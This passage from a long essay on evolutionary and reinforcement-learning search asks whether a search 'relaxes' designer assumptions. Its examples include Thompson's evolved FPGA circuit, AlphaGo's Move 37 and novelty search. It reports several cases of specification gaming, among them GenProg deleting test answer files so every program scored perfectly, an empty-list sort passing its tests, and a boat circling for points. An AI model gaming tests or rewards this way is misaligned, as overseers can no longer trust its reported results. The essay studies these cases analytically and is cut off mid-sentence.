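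Thompson removed the designer's assumption through several choices. The encoding allowed any cell to feed back into any other through its neighbours, without waiting for a clock. The score used the actual voltage instead of a 0 or a 1, after the on/off version of the test had failed. He also tested the circuits on a real chip, because a simulator that modelled only 0s and 1s would have excluded the in-between voltages, and the search could not have recovered them.

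Other things stayed fixed throughout:

- the 100 cells, with every other cell on the chip set to a constant value;
- the positions of the input and the output;
- links between neighbouring cells only, although the chip also had longer wires;
- the absence of a clock and of external components;
- the length of the genotype and the meaning of each bit.

An engineer would probably start with a clock, but the encoding excluded it. The search could not add one, just as Sims's program could not add round wheels. So Thompson lifted a constraint that makes circuits easy to understand and imposed another that made the task hard.

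The chip itself embodied the designers' assumption, since its makers built the gates to settle at 0 or 1. This presumably made some in-between behaviour rarer than on a chip built for analogue work. But the gates' tendency to settle did not change during the run, just as the number of cells and the speed of the wires did not. A matched searcher would use the same chip, so the tendency adds nothing to the suppression.

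An earlier robot experiment by Thompson and colleagues comes closer to giving a search a constraint it could relax. The robot had two wheels and two sonars and had to stay away from the walls of a small arena. A conventional design would time the sonar echoes, pass the numbers to a clocked controller and convert its outputs into motor pulses. Thompson and colleagues instead fed the raw echoes into a 32-bit memory. They let the genotype set the clock's frequency and whether each signal was synchronized to the clock. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well, both in simulation and in the real arena. One evolved controller had a 9 Hz clock, which synchronized the motor signals and one of the two internal signals, but not the sonar signals or the other internal signal.

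Whether signals waited for the clock could thus change as the population evolved. A population could in principle have evolved a bias towards clocked signals and later lost it, which would count as relaxing a constraint. But this one began with random strings, in which a signal is as likely to be clocked as unclocked, so it had no engineer's preference for clocks to lose. Thompson and colleagues had given up that preference when they let the genotype determine which signals were clocked.

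### Attempts to repeat the experiment

For more than twenty years hardly anyone could repeat the tone experiment. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the manufacturer for discontinuing the chip soon after Thompson's work. Later chips used secret or encrypted formats, so researchers no longer knew which bit controlled which part of the circuit. The work became possible again after hobbyists and researchers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip.

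Whitley and colleagues evolved a circuit on that chip to pulse at a set frequency. Their test counted how many times per second the output rose past 2 volts, and the score was one divided by the error in the count. The best circuit got the count right, but its output was an irregular series of dips in a constant high voltage, and the frequency drifted by as much as 100 Hz. Anyone who asks for an oscillator assumes that the pulses will be evenly spaced, but the test did not measure spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may have been too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

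The score also rose in a way that could be mistaken for insight. It took 70 generations to reach a quarter of its maximum, then five more to reach the maximum. Under the scoring formula, that jump means the error fell from about four pulses per second to about one.

Their circuit, like Thompson's, closely fit the hardware it evolved on. When they loaded the pulse circuit onto three other chips of the same model, two produced nothing and the third produced a completely different frequency. They had not yet evolved a tone discriminator. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving one by mapping Thompson's original chip onto the modern one, with a method that reconfigures the chip over 130 times faster than previous approaches. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke of one laboratory, but it doesn't establish whether the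 new circuit also used cells with no connection to the output.

Other researchers have extended the idea to materials that nobody designed for computing. *Evolution in Materio* describes work by Harding and Miller, who used a similar technique to make liquid crystal filter electrical signals. The search again exploits the physics of the material, but engineers have no rule that molecules in a liquid crystal must be fully on or off, so it would be odd to say that the search had relaxed one. The algorithm works the same way in both cases, and the difference is whether people had a convention for the solution to break.

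### Four loopholes from digital evolution

The collection by Lehman and colleagues contains cases with simpler assumptions. Four of them show how a search behaves when it does not include the designer's assumption.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its fitness function is the number of tests the changed program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The researchers had assumed the output would contain the same numbers as the input.

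This search may have had a partial counterpart of the assumption, because it started from a program written by a person to return those numbers. If GenProg makes small edits, most of the edited programs would still return them. The empty list would then be harder to reach because it is farther from the starting point, as with the padlock program that turns one wheel at a time. Any matched searcher would start from the same faulty program. Nothing in the description suggests that GenProg was less likely to try an edit because it would lose the numbers.

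The physicists who worked with Punch took for granted that two atoms cannot occupy the same point, but their energy model left this law out, and the search stacked carbon atoms on top of each other. For a person, the assumption has very wide scope, because giving it up would change nearly everything else they believe about matter. If the search had held the assumption, and scope worked as it does in people, solutions that violate it should have come late, but stacking atoms was the first loophole the physicists reported.

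They then changed the model to prevent stacking, and the next result had low energy but broke a different law of physics. At that point they ended the collaboration. As with Krcah's jumping creatures, the second exploit is not evidence of transfer, because two gaps in the model are enough to explain it.

Everyone involved in Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment presumably assumed that a larger braking force would register as larger. The evolving control programs did not represent this assumption, and an overflow in the simulator made it false. Feldt first looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and suspected the simulator only after finding none.

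In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, often won by playing a move extremely far from the other pieces. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

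The other students had assumed that play would stay in a reasonably small area. The network could make its move because it reported its choices through output units with an exponential response. If such a unit turns an internal value *x* into the coordinate eˣ, raising *x* from 2 to 14 moves the coordinate from about 7 to about 1.2 million. A network that had to choose from a fixed grid of squares could not have made the winning move. The student who chose the encoding made the distant squares reachable, probably without thinking about memory.

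The removal test does not apply to these searches, because none of them contained a state whose removal would make the loophole easier to find. Timing is easier to apply but can mislead. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The search then took five times as long, and the networks eventually reached the target by swinging the elbow so that the whole robot turned. The delay came from the simulated body, which a matched searcher would also have, so it would be wrong to count the whole delay as log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of suppression.

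In one GenProg experiment, success came even more abruptly than it does in the nine-dot puzzle. The fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and with the files missing, the test gave every program full marks, even though the others had not changed.

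Watson and Ficici provide better evidence because they compared how much of the search space each solution occupied. They evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and wondered whether the search would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel. Often it produced robots that spun their way to the light instead. They found that spinning solutions take up an extremely large part of the space of genotypes, while the textbook solution requires a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part. If the search contains no assumption about how a robot should drive, we would expect it to favor the more common solution, even though that solution looks strange to people.

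The stories in the collection are good evidence that a search can break an assumption without having held it, but poor evidence about how often this happens or whether some evolving populations do acquire constraints like the designer's. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Runs that did what the designer expected are missing, and so are those that found nothing. Most of the stories also lack the counts needed to estimate a search distribution. For example, the only description of how long Feldt's search took is "almost immediately".

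### Whether the insight belongs to the designer

If the search has no assumption to relax, the insight model may describe the person who reads the result. This fits Lehman and colleagues' definition of surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. They call surprise part of the experimenter's "subjective experience", and the experimenter has expectations that can change.

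Some of the stories fit this proposal well. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a problem about selectively forwarding an input signal, but the solutions seemed to contain too few rules to do the job. Hodjat's team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They were confused when they tested a solution on every possible case and it was right every time. They then looked closely and found that the order in which the system evaluated the rules was part of how the solution worked. The team had assumed that a solution consists only of its rules. That assumption led them to the wrong explanation and then to an impasse, which they resolved by seeing the solution differently.

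Carole Knibbe's story shows a milder form of the same change. Knibbe had helped build a model of evolving genomes and was disappointed with the results. She mentioned to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that genome size scaled with mutation rate, in both the coding and non-coding parts, and called this trivial. Duret replied that the non-coding result was a scoop because no model had predicted it. Knibbe already had the finding but needed Duret to point out why it mattered.

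Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer may never have thought of some details, and it is less clear what to say about these. A person can hold a constraint without being aware of it, as with the axe and the locked door. But sometimes a designer doesn't know something, and then there is no assumption to relax. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert. One player finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on. The platforms blinked and the points kept coming, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had made a different version, did not know of this bug. The researchers could not have foreseen it by thinking about the task differently, because they were missing a fact about the program.

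The sorting tests are different because their designers surely knew that an empty list contains nothing out of order. Like people who eventually solve the matchstick problem, they already had the knowledge they needed. The insight model makes sense for designers who knew enough to foresee the loophole, but hindsight makes it hard to judge which designers did. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know its outcome, and a reader who has just heard about the empty list will find it obvious.

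Even when designers have an insight, it comes after the search has found the solution. Hearing the answer to a type C problem may have changed how the Hamburg students saw equations, but that change wouldn't explain how the problem was solved. Similarly, Feldt's realisation about the simulator explains how he came to understand the braking programs, which already existed. The proposal therefore accounts for the designer's learning but not for the search's success, which has to be explained by its encoding, its test and many trials.

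Designers seem to carry something over from one case to the next. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a search will do, though new simulations still surprise them. Feldt's experience with the brake led him to propose using evolution to find faults in software, which others later recognised as important early work in a new field. This resembles a relaxed constraint staying relaxed, but ordinary learning would look the same. The change is not automatic either, since the physicists who worked with Punch corrected their model once and then gave up.

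Krakovna and colleagues say that specification gaming comes from a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and that a person has to correct the specification. They also ask whether one could design agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. Such an agent would need to represent those assumptions, which none of the searches described here did.

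Two years before publishing the tone experiment, Thompson argued in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* that the constraints of conventional design should be dropped wherever they limit what an evolving circuit could usefully do. He wrote that designers carefully avoid glitches, cross-talk between components and the brief transitions of switching gates, and that artificial evolution could put all of them to use. If anyone relaxed a constraint they had held, it was probably Thompson, before the search began. Even so, according to Lehman and colleagues, when he disabled the cells that had no connection to the rest of the circuit, he wrongly assumed that it would make no difference.

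## Reinforcement learning with and without human assumptions

Nobody reran Thompson's tone experiment with an engineer's preference for clocks built into the search, so we can't tell how much that preference would have hindered the search. Reinforcement learning allows closer comparisons. Researchers can give a person and a program the same game and hide the cues that the person's assumptions depend on. They can also train similar programs with and without examples of human behaviour.

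### What people know before a game begins

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and takes it to a door. They asked people to finish the game as quickly as possible without telling them the goal, but most people could guess it from the pictures. Then they redrew the game to hide different kinds of clue. The layout, reward and shortest route stayed the same, and a new group of 120 people played each version.

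Dubey and colleagues hid what the objects meant by replacing the key, the monster and the other objects with plain coloured blocks. In another version, they made the objects misleading, so that the spikes looked like ice cream, the ladders like fire, and the key and door like things to avoid. They hid which things were objects by covering every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing. They hid *affordances*, the actions that a thing's appearance suggests, by filling the empty space with textures resembling platforms and ladders. In a further version, they also gave each platform and ladder its own look, so that someone who had learned to climb one ladder could not recognise the next.

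| What the pictures hid | People's average time | People's average deaths | Effect on a learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 min | 3.3 | – |
| Meaning | 4.3 min | 11.1 | none significant |
| Meaning, with misleading pictures | 6.1 min | 13.7 | not tested |
| Which things are objects | 7.7 min | 20.2 | none significant |
| Affordances | 4.7 min | 10.7 | none significant |
| Affordances and similarity | 7.6 min | 14.8 | nearly twice as many steps |
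| All of these clues | 20 min | 40 | not tested |

The agent played a smaller game because the full one was too hard. It received a reward only at the end, so Dubey and colleagues used a learning method that also rewards curiosity. With ordinary pictures, people finished such a game in about 3,000 key presses and the agent in about four million. When new textures hid the meanings and affordances, people needed 6,500, and the agent still needed about four million.

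The agent had never assumed that keys open doors, so it lost nothing when the key looked like a plain block. Such assumptions greatly shorten the search for people. In the full game with ordinary pictures, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, compared with 42 of 120 people when the objects were plain blocks. But the new textures only doubled the number of key presses people needed, which leaves most of the gap between people and the agent unexplained. Some of that gap presumably comes from knowledge that changing the textures can't hide. For example, reversing the arrow keys raised people's time in the full game from 1.8 minutes to about three.

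The evidence about the agent is weaker than the evidence about people. Dubey and colleagues averaged five runs per version and included only runs that succeeded, so they could have missed a modest effect. The agent also had a built-in assumption. Its convolutional neural network applied the same pattern detectors to every part of the screen, so what it learned about one ladder carried over to others that looked the same. Dubey and colleagues think this is why the agent slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike. Even an agent that learns "from scratch" can therefore start with an assumption. This one was not a held constraint, because the network's structure was fixed throughout training.

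The version of the game with misleading pictures is the closest to the matchstick problem. A player has to touch what looks like an enemy and climb what looks like fire, and anyone who believes the pictures will put that off. The version with plain blocks requires the same actions without the misleading belief, so it is a rough removal test. People took about 40% longer with the misleading pictures than with the plain blocks. If we crudely treat the whole game as a single search with a constant chance of success, that difference corresponds to about half a bit of suppression.

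Dubey and colleagues also made a game in which a normally helpful assumption hurt players. The game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward. The program did not need to relax the players' constraint against exploring empty space, because it never had that constraint.

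### Move 37

AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, did start with human assumptions. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a typical position allows about 250 moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how DeepMind built the program:

1. They trained a *policy network* to predict people's next moves, using 30 million positions from games played online. It predicted 57% of moves correctly.
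2. They let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and made the moves from won games more probable. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They had the improved copy play millions of games against itself and trained a *value network* to predict the winner from a position.
4. In a real game, AlphaGo explores a tree of possible continuations, using the original policy network to suggest moves and the value network to help judge where they lead.

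At each step of a simulated continuation, AlphaGo follows the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) ∝ P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has followed it. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has followed most often.

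The human-trained policy network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but its influence shrinks as the search goes on. A favourite with a P of 0.5 starts with 5,000 times the bonus of a move with a P of one in 10,000. After the search has tried the favourite 4,999 times and the other move not at all, the two bonuses are equal. If the favourites lead to poor results, the search tries the unlikely move sooner. If that move then does well in simulation, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it, even though the policy network still gives it a low probability.

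In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, AlphaGo played Move 37, for which DeepMind gives a figure of one in 10,000. Google's account of the match describes this as the chance of a human playing the move. The figure presumably comes from AlphaGo's policy network, which was designed to estimate that chance. The published description covers the version that had beaten the European champion a few months earlier, but DeepMind says the version that played Lee worked similarly.

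Self-play matters because it let AlphaGo's value network learn from who won rather than from how people play, so it could rate a move highly even if few people would play it. Human play still had some influence on AlphaGo's evaluations. The value network's training games came from a network that was first trained to imitate people, and AlphaGo combined the value network's ratings with the results of quick simulated games, in which a simpler model trained to imitate people chose the moves.

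By the definitions used here, the policy network held a constraint against Move 37. It gave the move a low probability, which further training could have changed, and this made the search less likely to try it. About 325 points were empty then. A searcher with no preference among them would give each a probability of about 0.003, which is 31 times the policy network's figure, so the network suppressed the move by about five bits. The constraint also matched a human assumption, because the network had learned it from human games. Google writes that AlphaGo can find solutions that people "have been trained not to play", but training had also made the policy network unlikely to play them.

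AlphaGo got past this constraint in a way that resembles relaxation, particularly the kind Suzuki proposes for the T puzzle, where an unusual placement becomes more likely only because the usual ones lose strength. But AlphaGo's bonus for a move shrinks with every visit, whether the move turns out well or badly, so the process doesn't require failure, though failure speeds it up. There is also no sign that AlphaGo was stuck. Knoblich and colleagues expect a person's relaxed constraint to stay relaxed, whereas AlphaGo's policy network stayed the same during the game, and a new search of the same position would again start from one in 10,000.

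Self-play did cause a lasting change in the improved copy of the policy network, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the original. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the improved copy concentrated on a single best one. DeepMind kept the human assumptions because they usually guided the search well, and relied on the search to overcome them when they didn't.

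Move 37 was a legal way to win, not specification gaming, so it illustrates only how a program can hold a human assumption and get past it. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol won with a move to which DeepMind gave the same odds, one in 10,000. His move may well have been an insight, but we can't tell from the odds alone, because they describe what other people would have played, not what Lee had been assuming.

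### Learning Go and chess without human games

In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) calls Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to "think outside the box". AlphaGo had learned its box from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no such box. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and random moves, and that its designers gave it only the rules. It used the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo but learned its move probabilities by imitating the results of its own searches.

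Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". "No longer" is accurate for DeepMind's series of programs, but AlphaGo Zero itself had never been constrained by human knowledge. The change happened when its designers left out the human games, much as Thompson dropped the on/off rule before his search began.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The lack of human data can't explain all of that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two other comparisons are fairer. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It was stronger than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40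 days of training, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human data and some hand-designed inputs. The two programs may have had different amounts of training, but the results suggest that human assumptions helped early on and held the program back later.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about the *ladder*, a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders only late in training. It also discovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It had found the professional sequences through its own play and dropped them when something else worked better, though someone who saw only the final games might think it had learned them from people and then freed itself from them. Any constraint it relaxed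 during training was one it had acquired itself, as a search can when it settles on one solution too early.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) examined the 12 openings that people play most often and found that AlphaZero discovered all of them and played them frequently during training. A program can therefore follow a human convention without having inherited it. AlphaZero also had no inherited assumption to relax when it played something unusual.

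### A boat that circles for points

Unlike the Go programs, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had the wrong objective. Players score points by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it used the game to test learning agents. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

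This agent had no assumption that a racer should try to finish. A boat that steers at random is likely to hit a target long before it completes a lap, and each hit makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. Finishing takes a long series of good turns, so circling may have been easier to learn from the agent's starting point. OpenAI doesn't describe an earlier stage in which the agent raced properly and then stopped.

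People who play CoastRunners do hold the assumption, and it lowers their scores, but it is correct because the game is a race. OpenAI suggested having an agent learn from human demonstrations, reasoning that it would then try to finish the course because most people would. It also suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer what a racing game is usually for. Either method might give an agent a counterpart of the designers' assumption, which the agent could then, in principle, relax. OpenAI offered both methods as directions for research and did not present results for either on CoastRunners.

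### Why box surfing took so long

We have no training times for CoastRunners, but we do for a later OpenAI experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Both teams could grab objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

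| New strategy | Games of training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | about 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" boxes to the shelter | about 380 million |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers no way in. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. OpenAI says it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes too.

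About 270 million games passed between ramp-locking and surfing. Surfing needs other skills first. A seeker that has never learned to climb a ramp won't end up on top of a box, and until the hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter, an ordinary ramp is an easier way in. Surfing also takes several steps in the right order, and the seeker gets no reward for completing only some of them. If a person took that long, we might instead suspect an impasse followed by an insight, especially as the solution violates the basic assumption that you can't push a box while standing on it.

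Suppose, with invented numbers, that surfing takes five steps and that a seeker with no relevant skills has a one-in-20 chance of getting each step right. It would complete the whole sequence once in 3.2 million attempts. If practice with ramps raises the chance of one step to one in two, the sequence becomes ten times as common but still happens only once in 320,000 attempts. The seekers would need to complete it by chance many times before the reward made it a habit. We would therefore expect a long wait even if the seekers had no assumption to overcome.

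The training setup also strongly affected how far the agents progressed. With the two smallest batch sizes, which base each update on less experience, the agents never reached the stage of locking ramps. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting conditions less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared. Neither change involves beliefs about boxes, so the delay is poor evidence that the agents held a constraint.

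The hide-and-seek result doesn't rule out a constraint either. The order of discovery fits Knoblich and colleagues' idea of scope, since the strategy that most violates common sense came after the ordinary ones, but that strategy was also the most complicated, which could explain why it came later. Once the hiders had locked the ramps, the seekers may also have learned to ignore them, which would have made surfing less likely for a while. Checking this would require recording how often the seekers still went to a locked ramp as training continued. Even if they did learn to ignore locked ramps, that constraint would have come from their own failures and would not be the designers' belief about how boxes move.

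### Drivers with a little human data

More recent research on self-driving cars compares agents with and without human data more directly than these game-playing results do, though it measures collisions and realism, not loopholes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, with the same policy controlling every car. A driver earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that such a reward does not rule out driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

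For the comparison, they trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and added a penalty whenever the self-play policy departed from it. They then tested the resulting policies among cars that followed recorded human journeys. Policies trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of tests, compared with 0.7% for those trained with the penalty. In one example, the policy trained without human data squeezed through narrow gaps where the other waited for people to pass.

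However, the drivers with human data left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%). By the stated objective, the two kinds of driver did almost equally well, completing 96.8% and 96.7% of journeys without a collision or leaving the road, and the human data mainly changed how they failed. The recorded cars also could not react, so the test provides little evidence of how real drivers would respond.

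*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) describes a more recognisable case of specification gaming. In earlier simulations, agents received a reward on reaching their goal and then disappeared from the road, which encouraged them to accelerate unnaturally to get there sooner. Chang and colleagues rewarded self-play drivers for actions that were likely under a large model of human driving, and penalised them for departing from that model. This raised a realism score from 0.710 to 0.741, while a model trained mainly by imitation scored 0.766. An increase was to be expected, because the score measures resemblance to human driving.

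The two penalties discourage unusual behaviour to different degrees. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, but they apply it in opposite directions. If τ is the human model and π is the policy in training, then

- Cornelisse and colleagues penalise Σ τ(a) · log[τ(a) / π(a)];
- Chang and colleagues penalise Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)].

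Suppose that people reverse in one of every 1,000 situations and drive forwards otherwise, and that a policy reverses half the time. With natural logarithms, the first formula gives a penalty of 0.69 and the second gives 2.76. The first mainly penalizes a policy for neglecting what people do, while the second mainly penalizes it for doing what people don't do, so the second more strongly suppresses a loophole that no human driver would use.

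A driver trained this way plausibly holds a constraint that corresponds to a human one. Its learned avoidance of tight gaps could change, and the driver trained without human data shows roughly what the search would do without that constraint. But both studies trained their policies from scratch and kept pushing them towards human driving throughout, so neither shows whether reward alone would remove the habit. AlphaGo's improved policy network, by contrast, started from human play, and self-play could then change it. Removing the penalty halfway through a driver's training and recording how quickly aggressive driving appeared would directly test whether reinforcement learning relaxes a human assumption that an agent already holds.

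## Obstacles that blind search acquires as it runs

The simulated drivers learned their caution from recordings of people. A search can also develop an obstacle without human examples, because what has scored well so far changes what it is likely to try next. Knowing what the program contained at the start is therefore not enough to tell whether it holds a constraint when it finds a loophole.

### Peaks, valleys and flat ground

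Researchers often picture evolutionary search as a walk over hilly ground. Each genotype is a place, its fitness is the height there, and a mutation is a step. A *local optimum* is a peak from which every small step leads down, even if a higher peak exists elsewhere. The lower ground between two peaks is a *fitness valley*. Selection removes genotypes in the valley, so a population can stay on the lower peak for a very long time.

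The population also loses diversity as the search runs. Copies of the best genotypes replace the others until nearly all the members are alike, which researchers call convergence. Combining two almost identical parents produces little that is new, so the search then depends on mutation. If the population converges early, it may end up on a poor fitness peak because it has sampled so little of the search space.

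Some steps in a search leave fitness unchanged, and biologists call such movement *neutral drift*. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-bit genotype whose fitness is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A mutation from 00 to 01 leaves the fitness at 0, so selection does not oppose it, but it puts 11 only one mutation away.

A small change to the example creates a valley. Suppose 00 scores 1, 01 and 10 score 0, and 11 scores 2. Selection now removes the intermediate genotypes, so both bits usually have to change at once. In Thompson's tone experiment, mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits per offspring in a string of 1,800. At that rate, a particular bit changes in one in 667 offspring, and two particular bits change together in one in about 444,000. With 49 new offspring per generation, crossing the valley would take about 9,000 generations on average, nearly twice the length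 of Thompson's run.

More mutation shortens the wait, but too much scatters the population off the peak it has already reached. Thompson and colleagues cite a result from molecular biology that puts the limit at ln(*s*)/*l* mutations per bit, where *l* is the length of the genotype and *s* is the factor by which selection favours the best genotype over the rest. For values of *s* from 2 to 20, the limit is between 0.7 and 3 mutations per genotype.

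Thompson and colleagues argue that neutral drift makes it much harder to get stuck than the picture of hills suggests. A string of 1,800 bits has 1,800 neighbours one mutation away, and any of them may be the start of a level path away. Lehman and Stanley are less optimistic in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). On level ground the score doesn't guide the search, which may still stall for a long time if the way off requires an unlikely series of mutations.

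### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

A score can also lead a search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective *deceptive* and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the objective and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has produced before:

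1. It runs each candidate and records its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this is simply the place where the robot ends up.
2. It computes the candidate's novelty, ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), which is the average distance to the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. It breeds from the most novel candidates and adds those above a threshold to the archive.
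4. It checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An ordinary evolutionary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one the search had to pass through robots with much lower scores to find one that succeeded. A third version of the search chose parents at random.

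| How the search chose parents | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for ending near the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. But novelty search, which rewards robots for ending somewhere new, depends on having few ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, a robot could count as novel just by wandering to a new spot outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, and the search that rewarded ending near the goal solved it in two.

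### Whether a stuck population holds a constraint

A population that has settled on a peak can hold a constraint, but being stuck does not prove that it does. Showing this requires a comparison with a fresh population. If a fresh population would often reach a solution that the converged one hardly ever reaches, convergence is suppressing that solution. But when the solution is 40 mutations from both the peak and a random start, the converged population is stuck only because the solution is far away.

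The maze results allow a rough comparison between the ordinary search and one that chose parents at random. Both used the same kind of robot and the same mutations, but the random-parent search had no score to draw its population into dead ends. It solved the hard maze in four runs, and the ordinary search solved it in three. If each robot has a constant chance of success, that is a suppression of 0.4 bits, though the estimate depends on a difference of one run. Using novelty search as the baseline would give 5.6 bits, but it is not a matched searcher because its archive drives it away from places it has already been. The ordinary search did crowd into the dead ends, but few populations would have solved the maze even without that crowding. The maze therefore seems hard mostly because the search has to go far to reach a solution.

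The maze search's score did contain an assumption of its designers, that a robot ending nearer the goal has made progress. Nothing in Sims's program specified how a creature should move, so in this respect the maze search came closer to representing what its designers believed. But the score was fixed throughout a run, and the search could not relax it. Lehman and Stanley dropped the assumption themselves when they replaced the score.

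Lehman and Stanley also suggest that scoring a two-legged robot by distance may reward the one that falls the farthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Sims's towers may have been a local optimum of this kind. Once a population consists of tall, rigid bodies that fall well, a body that bends at a joint probably doesn't travel as far, so selection removes it. If that happened, the loophole made the intended solution harder to find, whereas in an insight problem the usual approach makes the surprising one harder to find. Nobody seems to have measured whether loopholes have this effect.

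### A network that learns to ignore colour

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer case of an acquired constraint. In it, people and small neural networks perform a task in which ignoring colour is right at first but later a mistake.

People watched clouds of orange or purple dots and pressed one of two keys. Nobody told them that the correct key depended on which way the dots were moving, so they had to learn this from feedback after each trial. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people chose the correct key about 60% of the time. Colour was random for the first 400 trials. After that, without any announcement, each colour always went with its own key. Participants could still answer by judging motion, but noticing the link with colour made even the hardest trials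 easy.

Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became informative. By this test, 49 of 99 people switched suddenly. Of these, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour. Another 18 people said they had used colour but had not improved abruptly enough to count.

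Löwe and colleagues selected the 99 participants by excluding 96 others who did not learn to judge motion well enough, but they note that earlier studies without this requirement found similar switches.

The networks were about as simple as a network can be. Each received one number for motion, *x*ₘ, and one for colour, *x*꜀, and gave its answer as

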